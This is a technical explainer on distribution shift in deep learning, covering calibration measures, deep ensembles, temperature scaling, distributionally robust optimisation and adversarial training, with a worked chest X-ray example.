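# Distributionally robust optimisation and uncertainty estimation under distribution shift in deep learning

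## What goes wrong when a network meets data unlike its training data?

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it receives in use. It is a central problem in deep learning. On shifted data, neural networks tend to make more errors and to remain too confident in their wrong predictions.

Four families of methods address this problem. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a network to do well on the worst distribution in a chosen set. Adversarial training uses inputs altered slightly to raise the network's loss. Ensembles combine several networks and use their disagreement as a warning. Calibration methods adjust the confidence in a prediction, or replace the prediction with a set of answers that should contain the right one with a stated probability.

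Suppose a team trains a network to classify chest X-rays from hospital A as "no finding" or "diseased", then installs it at hospital B. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case with two collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which differ in scanners, patient population and the share of patients who are ill.

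### Ordinary training and the kinds of shift

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Write ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss of a network with weights θ on an input x whose correct label is y. The loss is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. ERM chooses the weights that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

If the examples are independent draws from a distribution P, this average approaches the expected loss under P as n grows, for any fixed weights. Hospital B has a different distribution, Q, and a low average at hospital A puts no limit on the expected loss under Q without some assumption relating Q to P. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) bounds ERM's excess loss under Q for losses that change at a limited rate as the data change. The bound contains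 a term proportional to the distance between P and Q, and a matching example shows that this linear dependence cannot be improved. More X-rays from hospital A reduce the statistical error but do not reduce this term.

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y), and most standard names for shifts depend on which factor changes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes covariate, label, subpopulation and concept shift in these terms. Adversarial perturbation changes individual inputs.

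| Kind of shift | What changes | At hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The distribution of inputs, P(x). The relation between input and label stays. | Patients are older, so their lungs and hearts look different on average. |
| Label shift | The distribution of labels, P(y). The appearance of each class stays. | Three times as many patients are ill, with the same diseases. |
| Subpopulation shift | The proportions of groups in the data. Each group looks as before. | Bedside X-rays of very sick patients make up 40% of images instead of 5%. |
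| Concept shift | The relation between input and label, P(y given x). | Radiologists label faint shadows "diseased" that hospital A let pass. |
| Adversarial perturbation | Each input, by a small amount that raises the loss. | Someone alters pixels too slightly for a radiologist to notice. |

Some of these shifts are easier to correct than others. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that if only the patient population changes, a predictor from one site is equally valid at the other, provided that the training images cover the range of patients at the new site. A model too simple to fit the whole range may still need correcting, usually by weighting each training example by Q(x)/P(x). For label shift the weight is Q(y)/P(y). If 10% of patients are ill at hospital A and 30% at hospital B, each diseased example from A gets a weight of 3 and each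 healthy one a weight of 0.78. No such weighting corrects concept shift, and the hospital may have to label its images again. Concept shift can also be impossible to detect from unlabelled images, because if hospital B changed only its labelling rule and kept the same patients and scanners, its X-rays would look exactly as before.

Which assumption is reasonable depends on where the labels come from. If the label comes from a laboratory test, the disease causes the image's appearance, so the disease can plausibly become more common without changing how images of each class look. If a radiologist assigns the label by looking at the image, the image causes the label, and the mix of patients can plausibly change without affecting how the radiologist would label a given image.

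A change of scanner is harder to classify. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) counts it as covariate shift, along with the arrival of a new disease in a pandemic. Castro and colleagues classify it separately as "acquisition shift", because the anatomy stays the same while its image changes. The distinction matters in practice because a blurrier scanner can erase the signs of disease, which also changes the relation between image and label. Moves between hospitals usually involve several kinds of shift at once, as with the two chest X-ray collections.

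### Three separate failures

Suppose a network's accuracy is 90% on images from hospital A, with an average confidence of 90%, but its accuracy falls to 75% at hospital B. If average confidence also falls to 75%, a doctor can still use the confidence to judge roughly how far to rely on the network. If it stays at 90%, the network has also lost calibration, the agreement between its stated confidence and how often it is right. Calibration can also fail while accuracy holds steady. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) therefore treat calibration as "an orthogonal concern to accuracy".

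Now suppose someone feeds the network an X-ray of a hand. Neither label fits, so any confidence in either would be wrong, and the useful response is to flag the image. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection uses an uncertainty score to tell such unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. A network can be accurate and well calibrated on chest images and still assign the hand a 95% probability of "no finding", because its output layer has to divide a total probability of 1 between its two classes.

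### Measuring calibration and detection

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as the condition that, among all predictions with confidence p, a fraction p are right, for every p between 0 and 1. A finite test set rarely holds many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so the usual measure groups them into bins. Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

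ECE = Σ (bin size / n) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If a network makes 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6, its expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how many in each group are right. In the first group 48 are right, so the accuracy is 0.8 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. In the second group 24 are right, so the accuracy is 0.6 and the gap is zero. ECE weights each gap by the group's share of the predictions, which gives 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

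An ECE of 0.06 can hide larger errors within groups of patients. Suppose 20 of the 40 less confident predictions concern bedside X-rays, with 8 right, and the other 20 concern standard X-rays, with 16 right. Confidence is then 0.2 too high for the first group and 0.2 too low for the second, but ECE is still 0.06. Overconfident and underconfident predictions that share a bin cancel in the same way, and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) warns that a miscalibrated model can therefore score close to zero. Wide bins make this problem worse. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that most confidences of convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, fall into one or two of the usual 15 bins. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) found more error on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when it used finer bins.

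Small bins, by contrast, inflate ECE, because each gap enters as an absolute value and chance deviations add up instead of averaging out. A perfectly calibrated network with the same confidences as the example would still have an ECE of about 0.04 on average when measured on 100 predictions, so the measured 0.06 is much weaker evidence of miscalibration than it seems. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that binned ECE is most biased for perfectly calibrated models and calls the number of bins critical. ECE also covers only the top label, so with three or more classes it does not measure how the remaining probability is spread.

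The Brier score does not require bins. For each prediction, it takes the squared difference between each class's predicted probability and the outcome (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others) and averages these over the classes, though some authors sum them instead. Lower scores are better. With two classes, a correct prediction at confidence 0.9 scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

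If the task has two classes, the Brier score for the 100 predictions above is 0.198. A second network that made the same predictions, all with confidence 0.72, would have an ECE of zero because 72 of the 100 are right, but its confidence would not help identify the doubtful cases. Its Brier score is slightly worse, at 0.202. A drawback of the Brier score is that it mixes calibration with accuracy. Correcting the first network's overconfident 0.9 to 0.8 would lower its score only to 0.192, and the remaining 0.192 comes from the uncertainty of the predictions themselves. A worse Brier score at hospital B may therefore reflect lost accuracy alone.

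The standard measure for detecting unfamiliar inputs is AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. If three unfamiliar images have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two familiar ones have 0.5 and 0.2, the unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a network can have a high AUROC and still be poorly calibrated.

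### Noise and lack of knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. For example, some patients with early pneumonia have X-rays that look like those of healthy people, and no number of training images will let a network separate them by X-ray alone. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. Hospital A may have treated so few children that many different rules for reading a child's X-ray fit its data equally well. More examples of children would reduce this uncertainty.

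In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress that the border between the two is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can fall on either side depending on the class of model and the features it uses. If the hospital adds a blood test to the inputs, some of what was noise becomes learnable.

### How a deep ensemble works

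A deep ensemble is meant to reveal epistemic uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks (five by default) separately on the full training set and average their predicted probabilities. The networks share an architecture but start from different random weights and see the examples in a different random order. Training each network on its own random resample of the data is another common way to make members differ, but it hurt performance in their experiments; such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Their method also includes optional adversarial training, so it already combined two of the four families.

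Separate starting points lead training to different solutions that fit the data about equally well. On X-rays like those of hospital A the training data constrain all of them and they tend to agree. Elsewhere they are free to differ, and the usual measure of how much they differ is mutual information. Let H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p be the entropy of a prediction in bits, which is zero for a certain prediction and, with two classes, 1 for an even split. Then

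mutual information = H(average prediction) − average of the members' H

If two ensemble members both assign probability 0.5 to disease, their average prediction has 1 bit of entropy, and so does each individual prediction. The mutual information is the difference, which is zero, so all the uncertainty counts as noise. If one member instead assigns 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but each individual prediction has only 0.47 bits of entropy. The mutual information is then 0.53 bits, which reflects a disagreement that the average prediction doesn't show.

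Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, doubt that mutual information measures ignorance. A belief spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1 usually represents complete ignorance, yet its mutual information is only about 0.28 bits. An ensemble reaches the maximum of 1 bit when half its members are certain of disease and the other half are certain of health. The measure therefore reflects disagreement between models more than ignorance. Five to ten members are also a coarse sample of the models that fit the data, and if they all make the same confident mistake, their mutual information is zero.

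### How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling corrects a classifier's confidence after training. The classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single number T before the softmax. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2. The order of the logits does not change, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. Practitioners choose the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out data.

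Guo and colleagues attribute the overconfidence that temperature scaling corrects to training. Once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still lower its loss by raising its confidence. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. These figures are for networks of 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) re-examined the claim that modern networks are poorly calibrated, and Gillis and Trappenberg read it as showing that newer networks are often better calibrated before any correction.

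Temperature scaling divides the logits of every input by the same number T, so it cannot single out inputs that are unlike the training data. With two classes, it never changes which of two images has the higher confidence, so the AUROC of a detector that relies on confidence stays the same.

### What each method assumes about the data in use

Li and colleagues note that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible without any information about the shift. Castro and colleagues call learning from the training set "arguably pointless" when the test data can differ from it without limit. Every method therefore assumes something about Q.

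DRO assumes that Q lies in the chosen set of distributions. Adversarial training assumes that inputs change only slightly and keep their labels, but a new scanner may change every image by far more than the permitted amount. An ensemble helps detect strange inputs if its members disagree on them, but five networks with the same architecture and training images may not disagree about the hand.

Calibration methods need held-out data that resemble the data in use. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that training, validation and test data all come from one distribution. Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage need a similar condition to hold. Hospital B could check this condition with its own labelled X-rays, but Castro and colleagues observe that images in clinical use arrive without confirmed labels.

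## How does training against the worst nearby distribution work?

DRO chooses the network weights θ that minimise the expected loss under the worst distribution in its chosen set, called the ambiguity set U:

min over θ of [ sup over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)] ]

E_Q is the expected value under Q, and sup (the supremum) is the maximum, or the limit the values approach if no distribution attains a maximum. The set is usually a ball containing every distribution within a chosen distance (the radius) of the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n training examples probability 1/n. At radius zero, the ball contains only the empirical distribution, so DRO reduces to ERM.

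*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a shop should order when it knows only the mean and variance of demand. Early work mostly used sets of distributions with fixed moments such as these. Because very different distributions can share the same moments, these sets include implausible distributions that plentiful data could rule out. Balls around the distribution of the observed data avoid this problem because their radius can shrink as data accumulate.

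Suppose a network has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.3 on four training X-rays. ERM minimises their mean, 0.5. If Q could put all its probability on any one X-ray, the worst case would be 1.3. The forms of DRO below give values between 0.5 and 1.3, depending on how they measure the distance between distributions.

Training usually alternates between two steps. The algorithm first holds θ fixed and finds the worst distribution, or an approximation to it. It then holds that distribution fixed and takes a gradient step on θ to lower the expected loss. If the worst distribution gives example i probability qᵢ, the gradient is Σ qᵢ ∇ℓᵢ, the usual sum with unequal weights.

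### Reweighting the examples

An f-divergence measures how far one distribution reweights another. If Q gives example i probability qᵢ, the ratio of new to old probability is wᵢ = n qᵢ. The divergence is the average of f(wᵢ) over the examples, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses f(w) = w log w − w + 1, and the average simplifies to Σ qᵢ log(n qᵢ).

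Finding the worst distribution in such a ball means choosing n probabilities. Duality replaces this with a minimisation over two numbers, λ ≥ 0 and η:

worst case = min over λ, η of [ λr + η + (1/n) Σ λ f*((ℓᵢ − η)/λ) ]

Here r is the radius and f*(t) is the largest value of tw − f(w) over all w. λ is the penalty per unit of divergence, and η enforces the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the two sides are equal for sets of reweighted examples if r is positive and f is continuous at 1.

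For the KL divergence, the best η has a closed form. Fix λ and maximise Σ qᵢℓᵢ − λ Σ qᵢ log(n qᵢ), the expected loss minus the price of the divergence. Setting the derivatives to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to 1, makes qᵢ proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/λ). Substituting this back gives the entropic risk, λ log((1/n) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/λ)), and the worst case over the ball is

min over λ > 0 of [ λr + λ log((1/n) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/λ)) ]

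The penalty weight λ is also a temperature, since it divides the losses before the exponential just as temperature scaling divides logits. At λ = 1, the four X-rays get probabilities of about 0.15, 0.16, 0.20 and 0.49. Their expected loss is 0.76 and their KL divergence from equal weights is 0.14, so the entropic risk is about 0.63. The worst-case expected loss over a KL ball with exactly that divergence as its radius is also 0.76. Raising λ to 10 lowers the entropic risk to 0.51, close to the mean loss, while λ = 0.1 raises it to 1.16, close to the largest loss.

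With the chi-square divergence, f(w) = (w − 1)², the worst case in a small ball is the mean loss plus √(r × variance of the losses), as long as no weight would have to be negative. The four losses have a variance of 0.225, so a radius of r = 0.2 gives 0.5 + 0.21 = 0.71. If two networks have the same mean loss, the one with more uneven losses therefore has a higher worst-case loss. Kuhn and colleagues credit Duchi and Namkoong with showing this close relation to a variance penalty.

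Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a risk measure also used in finance, limits each weight directly. At level α, no example may have more than 1/α times its usual probability. The worst distribution gives the examples with the highest losses as much probability as the limit allows, until the probabilities sum to 1. If αn is a whole number, the worst-case loss is the average of the largest αn losses. For the four X-rays and α = 0.5, each probability can be at most 0.5, so the worst-case loss is (0.4 + 1.3)/2 = 0.85.

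CVaR follows from the general dual by setting f to zero for weights between 0 and 1/α and to infinity elsewhere:

CVaR = min over η of [ η + (1/(αn)) Σ max(ℓᵢ − η, 0) ]

With η = 0.4, only the loss of 1.3 exceeds the threshold, and the formula gives 0.4 + 0.9/2 = 0.85. Any threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 gives the same value.

CVaR also bounds the average loss of every subgroup that makes up at least a fraction α of the training data, including subgroups that nobody has labelled. A distribution confined to a subgroup with share s multiplies each member's probability by 1/s, which is within the limit of 1/α whenever s is at least α. A drawback is that an X-ray with the wrong label tends to have a high loss, so CVaR gives it extra weight, just as it does a rare but correctly labelled case.

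Reweighting makes no difference if the loss only counts errors. A classifier that gets 10% of its training examples wrong has a CVaR of 0.2 at α = 0.5, and lowering the ordinary error rate lowers CVaR in proportion. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 result by Hu and co-authors that DRO over an unstructured f-divergence ball reduces to ERM under classification losses. Networks train on smoother losses, such as the negative log of the correct label's probability, for which DRO and ERM can favour different network weights. Even so, the result suggests that training against a worst case over individual examples need not change the classifier's pattern of errors.

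### Running the reweighting on mini-batches

Networks train on mini-batches, small random samples of the data, because computing every loss before each step is too slow. The direct approach is to solve for the worst-case weights on the examples within each batch. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) does this for CVaR by sorting the losses in the batch, keeping the largest fraction α and taking a gradient step on their average. The paper sets α to at least 0.5, because at 0.3 only 38 of the 128 examples in a batch would remain and the gradients could become large and unstable.

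For the entropic risk, the algorithm computes λ log(mean exp(ℓ/λ)) over the batch and differentiates it. Hanselle and colleagues use this form, optionally after dividing the batch into cells and averaging the losses within each cell.

Both versions underestimate the worst case on average. The CVaR formula uses one threshold η for the full data set, whereas the batch version fits a new threshold to each batch. The average of the batch minima cannot exceed the minimum for the full data set. Suppose each batch contains two independent draws from the four X-rays and α = 0.5, so that the batch objective is the larger of the two losses. Its average over all possible batches is 0.74, compared with the true CVaR of 0.85.

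*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) bounds this error for CVaR by a multiple of 1/√(αb), where b is the batch size and αb is the expected number of tail examples in a batch. With α = 0.01 and b = 64, αb is below one and the bound is vacuous. The analysis is much more favourable for moderate α. The number of gradient computations needed to reach a given accuracy does not depend on training set size.

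In their experiments with linear models on images of digits and on ImageNet, the sampling methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than methods that use the full data at every step. The batch error was negligible even with batches of 10. They also designed an estimator that nearly removes the bias, but its extra variance made it worse in practice than an ordinary mini-batch with a well-chosen size and learning rate. The speed guarantees assume a convex loss, so they do not directly apply to deep networks, whose losses are not convex.

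Another way to avoid the bias is to treat η as a trainable parameter. The CVaR formula is an ordinary average once η is fixed, so stochastic gradient descent can update θ and η together. This works less well for a chi-square ball with a fixed radius, because the dual also divides by λ, which makes the gradients unstable. Levy and colleagues cite a report by Namkoong and Duchi that the method fails to converge in practice for this type of ball.

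### Taking the worst group

Group DRO uses groups that someone has defined in advance, such as bedside and standard X-rays. It minimises the largest of the groups' average losses:

min over θ of [ max over groups g of (average loss in g) ]

The group DRO objective is also a worst case over distributions, namely all mixtures of the groups. A mixture's expected loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so no mixture can be worse than the worst single group. If the groups in the example are (0.1, 1.3) and (0.2, 0.4), their average losses are 0.7 and 0.3, and the objective is 0.7.

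The objective depends heavily on how the examples are grouped. In the first group, the easy X-ray's low loss partly offsets the loss of 1.3. If the groups were (0.1, 0.2) and (0.4, 1.3), the objective would be 0.85, the same as CVaR for the worst half. Unlike CVaR, group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but it can give full weight to a group of any size. To protect a group that makes up 1% of the data, CVaR would need an α of 0.01, and it would then also cover every other set of that size, including the 1% of examples with the highest losses.

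Switching all the weight to whichever group is currently worst would make training erratic, because the ranking can change from one batch to the next. The standard algorithm, by Sagawa and colleagues, keeps a weight q for each group and changes it gradually:

1. Compute the loss ℓ of each group present in the batch.
2. Multiply each of these groups' weights q by exp(sℓ), where s is a step size, then divide all the weights by their sum.
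3. Take a gradient step on θ to lower Σ qℓ.

The multiplicative form follows from the KL calculation above. Maximising Σ qℓ minus 1/s times the KL divergence from the previous weights makes each new weight proportional to its old value times exp(sℓ). If both groups start with a weight of 0.5 and s = 1, losses of 0.7 and 0.3 change the weights to 0.60 and 0.40. After ten steps at these losses, the first group's weight would reach 0.98. In practice, the gradient steps should lower the first group's loss, and once it falls below the other group's, the weights start to move back.

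Hanselle and colleagues describe group DRO more generally as training against the worst group proportions within a KL ball. A small radius allows only modest changes in the mix, and a large enough one allows all the weight to go on the worst single group. Rare groups are hard to handle in practice either way, because each batch contains few of their examples and so gives a noisy estimate of their loss.

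Little theory guarantees that such alternating updates converge for deep networks. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) note in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* that gradient methods for problems of this type can cycle or diverge. They prove that alternating updates between two wide two-layer networks converge when the underlying objective is strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's. The required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples, and group DRO on a deep network does not meet these conditions.

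### Moving the examples

The Wasserstein distance is the least cost of moving probability mass to turn one distribution into another. Let d(z, z′) be the distance between two examples, each consisting of an input and a label. A transport plan γ specifies how much probability to move from each z to each z′, and the order-1 distance W₁ is the smallest average distance that any valid plan can achieve:

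W₁(P, Q) = min over plans γ of E_γ[d(z, z′)]

If each of the four X-rays moves by 0.1, the average distance moved is 0.1. If one moves by 0.4 and the rest stay in place, the average is 0.4/4, which is also 0.1. A ball of radius 0.1 contains both resulting distributions. Many formulations set the distance between examples with different labels to infinity, so that only the image can move.

The worst distribution in this ball could put probability on any input whatever, which makes a direct search hopeless. Duality reduces the problem to a separate search around each example:

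worst case = min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λr + (1/n) Σ sup over z of (ℓ(z) − λ d(z, zᵢ)) ]

Here λ is the penalty per unit of distance for moving probability. Each example moves to wherever its loss, minus λ times the distance moved, is highest. Half of the result, that the right-hand side is never below the worst-case expected loss, can be proved in one step. For any distribution in the ball, the expected loss equals the average of ℓ(z) − λ d(z, zᵢ) under its transport plan, plus λ times the average distance moved. The first term is at most the average of the suprema, and the second is at most λr.

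The other half is strong duality, which means that the best λ closes the gap. Kuhn and colleagues credit the first proofs, for the order-1 distance around a finite set of examples, to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, and to Zhao and Guan. Blanchet and Murthy, and Gao and Kleywegt, extended the result to general transport costs and reference distributions. The version that Kuhn and colleagues prove requires a positive radius, an average training loss that is not minus infinity, and a loss that is upper semicontinuous, meaning that its value cannot suddenly drop at the limit of a sequence of points.

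### From transport to a penalty on the weights

The dual gives a simple bound if the loss has a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast it can change: |ℓ(z) − ℓ(z′)| ≤ L d(z, z′) for all pairs. At λ = L, moving an example costs at least as much as it gains, so every example might as well stay where it is. The dual then gives

worst case ≤ average training loss + L × r

With L = 2 and r = 0.1, the worst case for the four X-rays is at most 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

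For some simple models the bound is exact. Take a linear classifier with weight vector w, labels y of +1 or −1, and the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). The loss has Lipschitz constant ‖w‖ in x, so if labels cannot change, DRO minimises the average loss plus r‖w‖, a familiar form of regularisation. The norm depends on how the ball measures distance. Euclidean distance between images gives the Euclidean norm of w, whereas measuring distance by the largest change in any pixel gives the sum of the absolute weights.

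The bound is exact when inputs can move arbitrarily far. If a small share ε of the probability moves a distance r/ε towards the wrong side of the classifier, the average distance moved is r, however small ε is. Far from the boundary, the loss rises by almost ‖w‖ per unit of distance, so the expected loss rises by almost r‖w‖. Real pixels have a limited range, so the true worst case may be below the bound, and the penalty then guards against images that no scanner could produce. Kuhn and colleagues report that the bound is also exact for many linear models with convex losses and some with nonconvex losses.

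Squared loss has no Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs, because its slope grows with the error. In an order-1 ball, moving a tiny share of the probability far enough would raise the expected loss without limit. Other versions of the distance prevent this by weighting long moves more heavily or by limiting how far each example may move. For a linear model with coefficients β and a small radius r, Hanselle and colleagues give a formula in which DRO adds approximately 2r‖β‖ times the average absolute error to the mean squared error. The same term appears if each input may move by at most r, because an error of size |e| can then grow to |e| + r‖β‖, whose square is e² + 2r‖β‖|e| + r²‖β‖². The penalty is therefore larger when the model fits badly.

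Such a formula is rarely available for a deep network. The network's Lipschitz constant has to hold over the whole input space, so it can be far larger than the slopes near real images, which can make the bound loose. The algorithm can instead search for the moved inputs numerically. With λ fixed, it starts from a training image, takes a few gradient steps on the pixels to raise ℓ(z) − λ × cost, and then updates θ on the resulting image. Suppose the cost is the squared distance, λ = 10, and the loss rises at a rate of 2 in the steepest direction. The search then maximises 2d − 10d², where d is the distance moved, so it moves the image by 0.1 and raises its loss by 0.2. Adversarial training uses nearly the same procedure, but with a fixed limit on the movement instead of a penalty.

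### Which shifts each set contains

The two kinds of ball contain different shifts. If the share of bedside X-rays rises from 5% to 40%, as in the earlier example of subpopulation shift, reweighting can reproduce the change by giving each bedside image 8 times its usual weight and each standard image 0.63 times. Reweighting cannot reproduce the effect of a new scanner that slightly blurs every image, because the blurred images are not in the training set and no weighting can create them.

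| Set | Worst case for the four losses | Bedside share rises from 5% to 40% | New scanner blurs every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball | 0.76 at radius 0.14 | Included at a radius of 0.56 or more | Never included |
| CVaR | 0.85 at α = 0.5 | Included if α is 0.125 or less | Never included |
| Group DRO | 0.7 | Included if bedside and standard are the groups | Never included |
| Wasserstein ball, order 1 | At most 0.7 at radius 0.1, L = 2 | Needs a radius of at least 0.35 × the distance between the two kinds of image | Included if the average change is within the radius |

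A small Wasserstein ball has the opposite weakness, because it excludes large changes in the proportions of different kinds of image. Raising the bedside share by 35 percentage points means turning 35% of the images from standard into bedside X-rays. If the two kinds are at least 10 units apart, the new distribution is at a Wasserstein distance of at least 3.5, whereas a ball of radius 0.1 allows the share to change by at most 1 percentage point. A ball large enough to include the new proportions would also include distributions in which every image has moved by 3.5 units, possibly far enough to erase the signs of disease while the label stays "diseased". Training on such images would penalise the network for reading them correctly.

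None of these sets handles concept shift well. Reweighting cannot produce hospital B's new rule for faint shadows, and neither can a transport cost that forbids label changes. A finite cost for changing a label would allow the new rule, but also many arbitrary relabellings.

KL and chi-square balls confine Q to the training examples, because the divergence becomes infinite as soon as Q gives probability to any other input. Total variation distance is also an f-divergence, and it equals half the average of |w − 1| when Q only reweights the examples. It stays finite when Q gives probability to new inputs, so a total variation ball of radius 0.1 can move 10% of the probability to the worst possible input, however far away it is. Kuhn and colleagues note that DRO researchers often add a restriction to rule this out.

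*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) argues on these grounds that KL-type balls leave out too many relevant distributions. In a numerical test, it also finds the Wasserstein worst-case distribution more realistic than the one from the Burg entropy, another f-divergence. The argument is reasonable where inputs vary continuously, but it is weaker for a change in the mix of patients, where the relevant distributions are reweightings and a Wasserstein ball includes them only if its radius is large.

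### Sets that both reweight and move

Several sets allow examples to change both weight and position. Kernel sets use the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, taken over all functions in a chosen class. It remains finite under either kind of change. Sinkhorn sets add an entropy term to the transport cost, which spreads each example's probability over many nearby inputs instead of sending it all to the worst one. The dual then contains a smooth log-average of exponentials in place of the supremum over z.

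A more direct combination reweights the examples first and moves them afterwards. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, study the distance

D(Q, P) = min over R of [ f-divergence of R from P + transport cost from R to Q ]

The intermediate distribution R reweights P, and moving R's probability mass gives Q. For the KL divergence, the dual is the entropic formula with each loss ℓᵢ replaced by its value after the transport search, sup over z of (ℓ(z) − λ × cost). If each X-ray in the example can move by up to 0.1 at no cost but no further, and this raises each loss by 0.2, the four losses become 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5. Their entropic risk at λ = 1 rises from 0.63 to 0.83. Training then gives the most weight to the images with the highest losses after the move.

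Before each update of θ, the algorithm perturbs each input in the mini-batch to raise its loss, then takes the log of the average exponentiated loss over the batch. Hanselle and colleagues combine both steps in one training procedure, with a separate setting for the strength of each. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) develops approximations for a broader class of problems, in which one ambiguity set can combine Wasserstein, f-divergence and moment sets.

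## How is adversarial training related to Wasserstein robustness?

Standard adversarial training is a form of Wasserstein DRO. It minimises the average loss on the worst permitted version of each training input:

min over θ of [ (1/n) Σ sup over x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x′, yᵢ) ]

Here ε is the fixed limit on each input's perturbation. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, prove that finding the exact worst perturbed version of an input is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, which are very common, so training must use approximations. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), from Madry and colleagues. PGD starts at a random point within the limit and changes the pixels in several small steps to raise the loss. If a step exceeds the limit, PGD moves the image back to the nearest permitted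 image. Most experiments measure a perturbation by the largest change in any pixel value. A common choice of ε is 8/255, which is 8 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

### Why a fixed limit gives an infinity-order ball

The infinity-order Wasserstein distance, W∞, measures the largest distance that any of the probability moves, while the order-1 distance measures the average. If one of four X-rays moves by 0.4 and the rest stay in place, the infinity-order distance is 0.4 and the order-1 distance is 0.1.

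Adversarial training is DRO over a W∞ ball of radius ε, provided that labels cannot change. The argument has three steps:

1. For any distribution Q in the ball, some plan moves every part of the probability by at most ε.
2. All the probability of example i therefore ends up within ε of xᵢ, where the loss is at most the supremum in the formula above. The expected loss under Q is at most the average of these suprema.
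3. Moving every example to its own worst point within ε produces a distribution that is also in the ball, and its expected loss equals that average. If a supremum has no worst point, the moves can come as close to it as desired.

The worst-case loss over the ball therefore equals the adversarial training loss. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) state the same equivalence in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* and credit Staib and Jegelka with interpreting adversarial training as a special case of Wasserstein DRO.

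### One budget for all inputs

A Wasserstein ball of finite order p and radius δ instead limits the mean of (distance moved)ᵖ to at most δᵖ. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so this ball contains every distribution in the W∞ ball of the same radius, and the worst-case loss over it is at least as high. It also contains distributions that leave some inputs in place and move others further than δ.

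Suppose the data consist of two X-rays, each with probability 0.5, and a classifier labels both correctly. The first is 0.1 from the decision boundary and the second is 0.4 from it, and an input that reaches the boundary counts as an error. If each image may move by at most 0.06, neither reaches the boundary and the error rate stays at zero. An adversary with an order-1 Wasserstein budget of 0.06 can move all of the first X-ray's probability to the boundary, which uses 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or five-sixths of the budget. The remaining 0.01 can move 0.01 / 0.4 = 0.025 of the second X-ray's probability to the boundary, so the error rate rises to 0.525.

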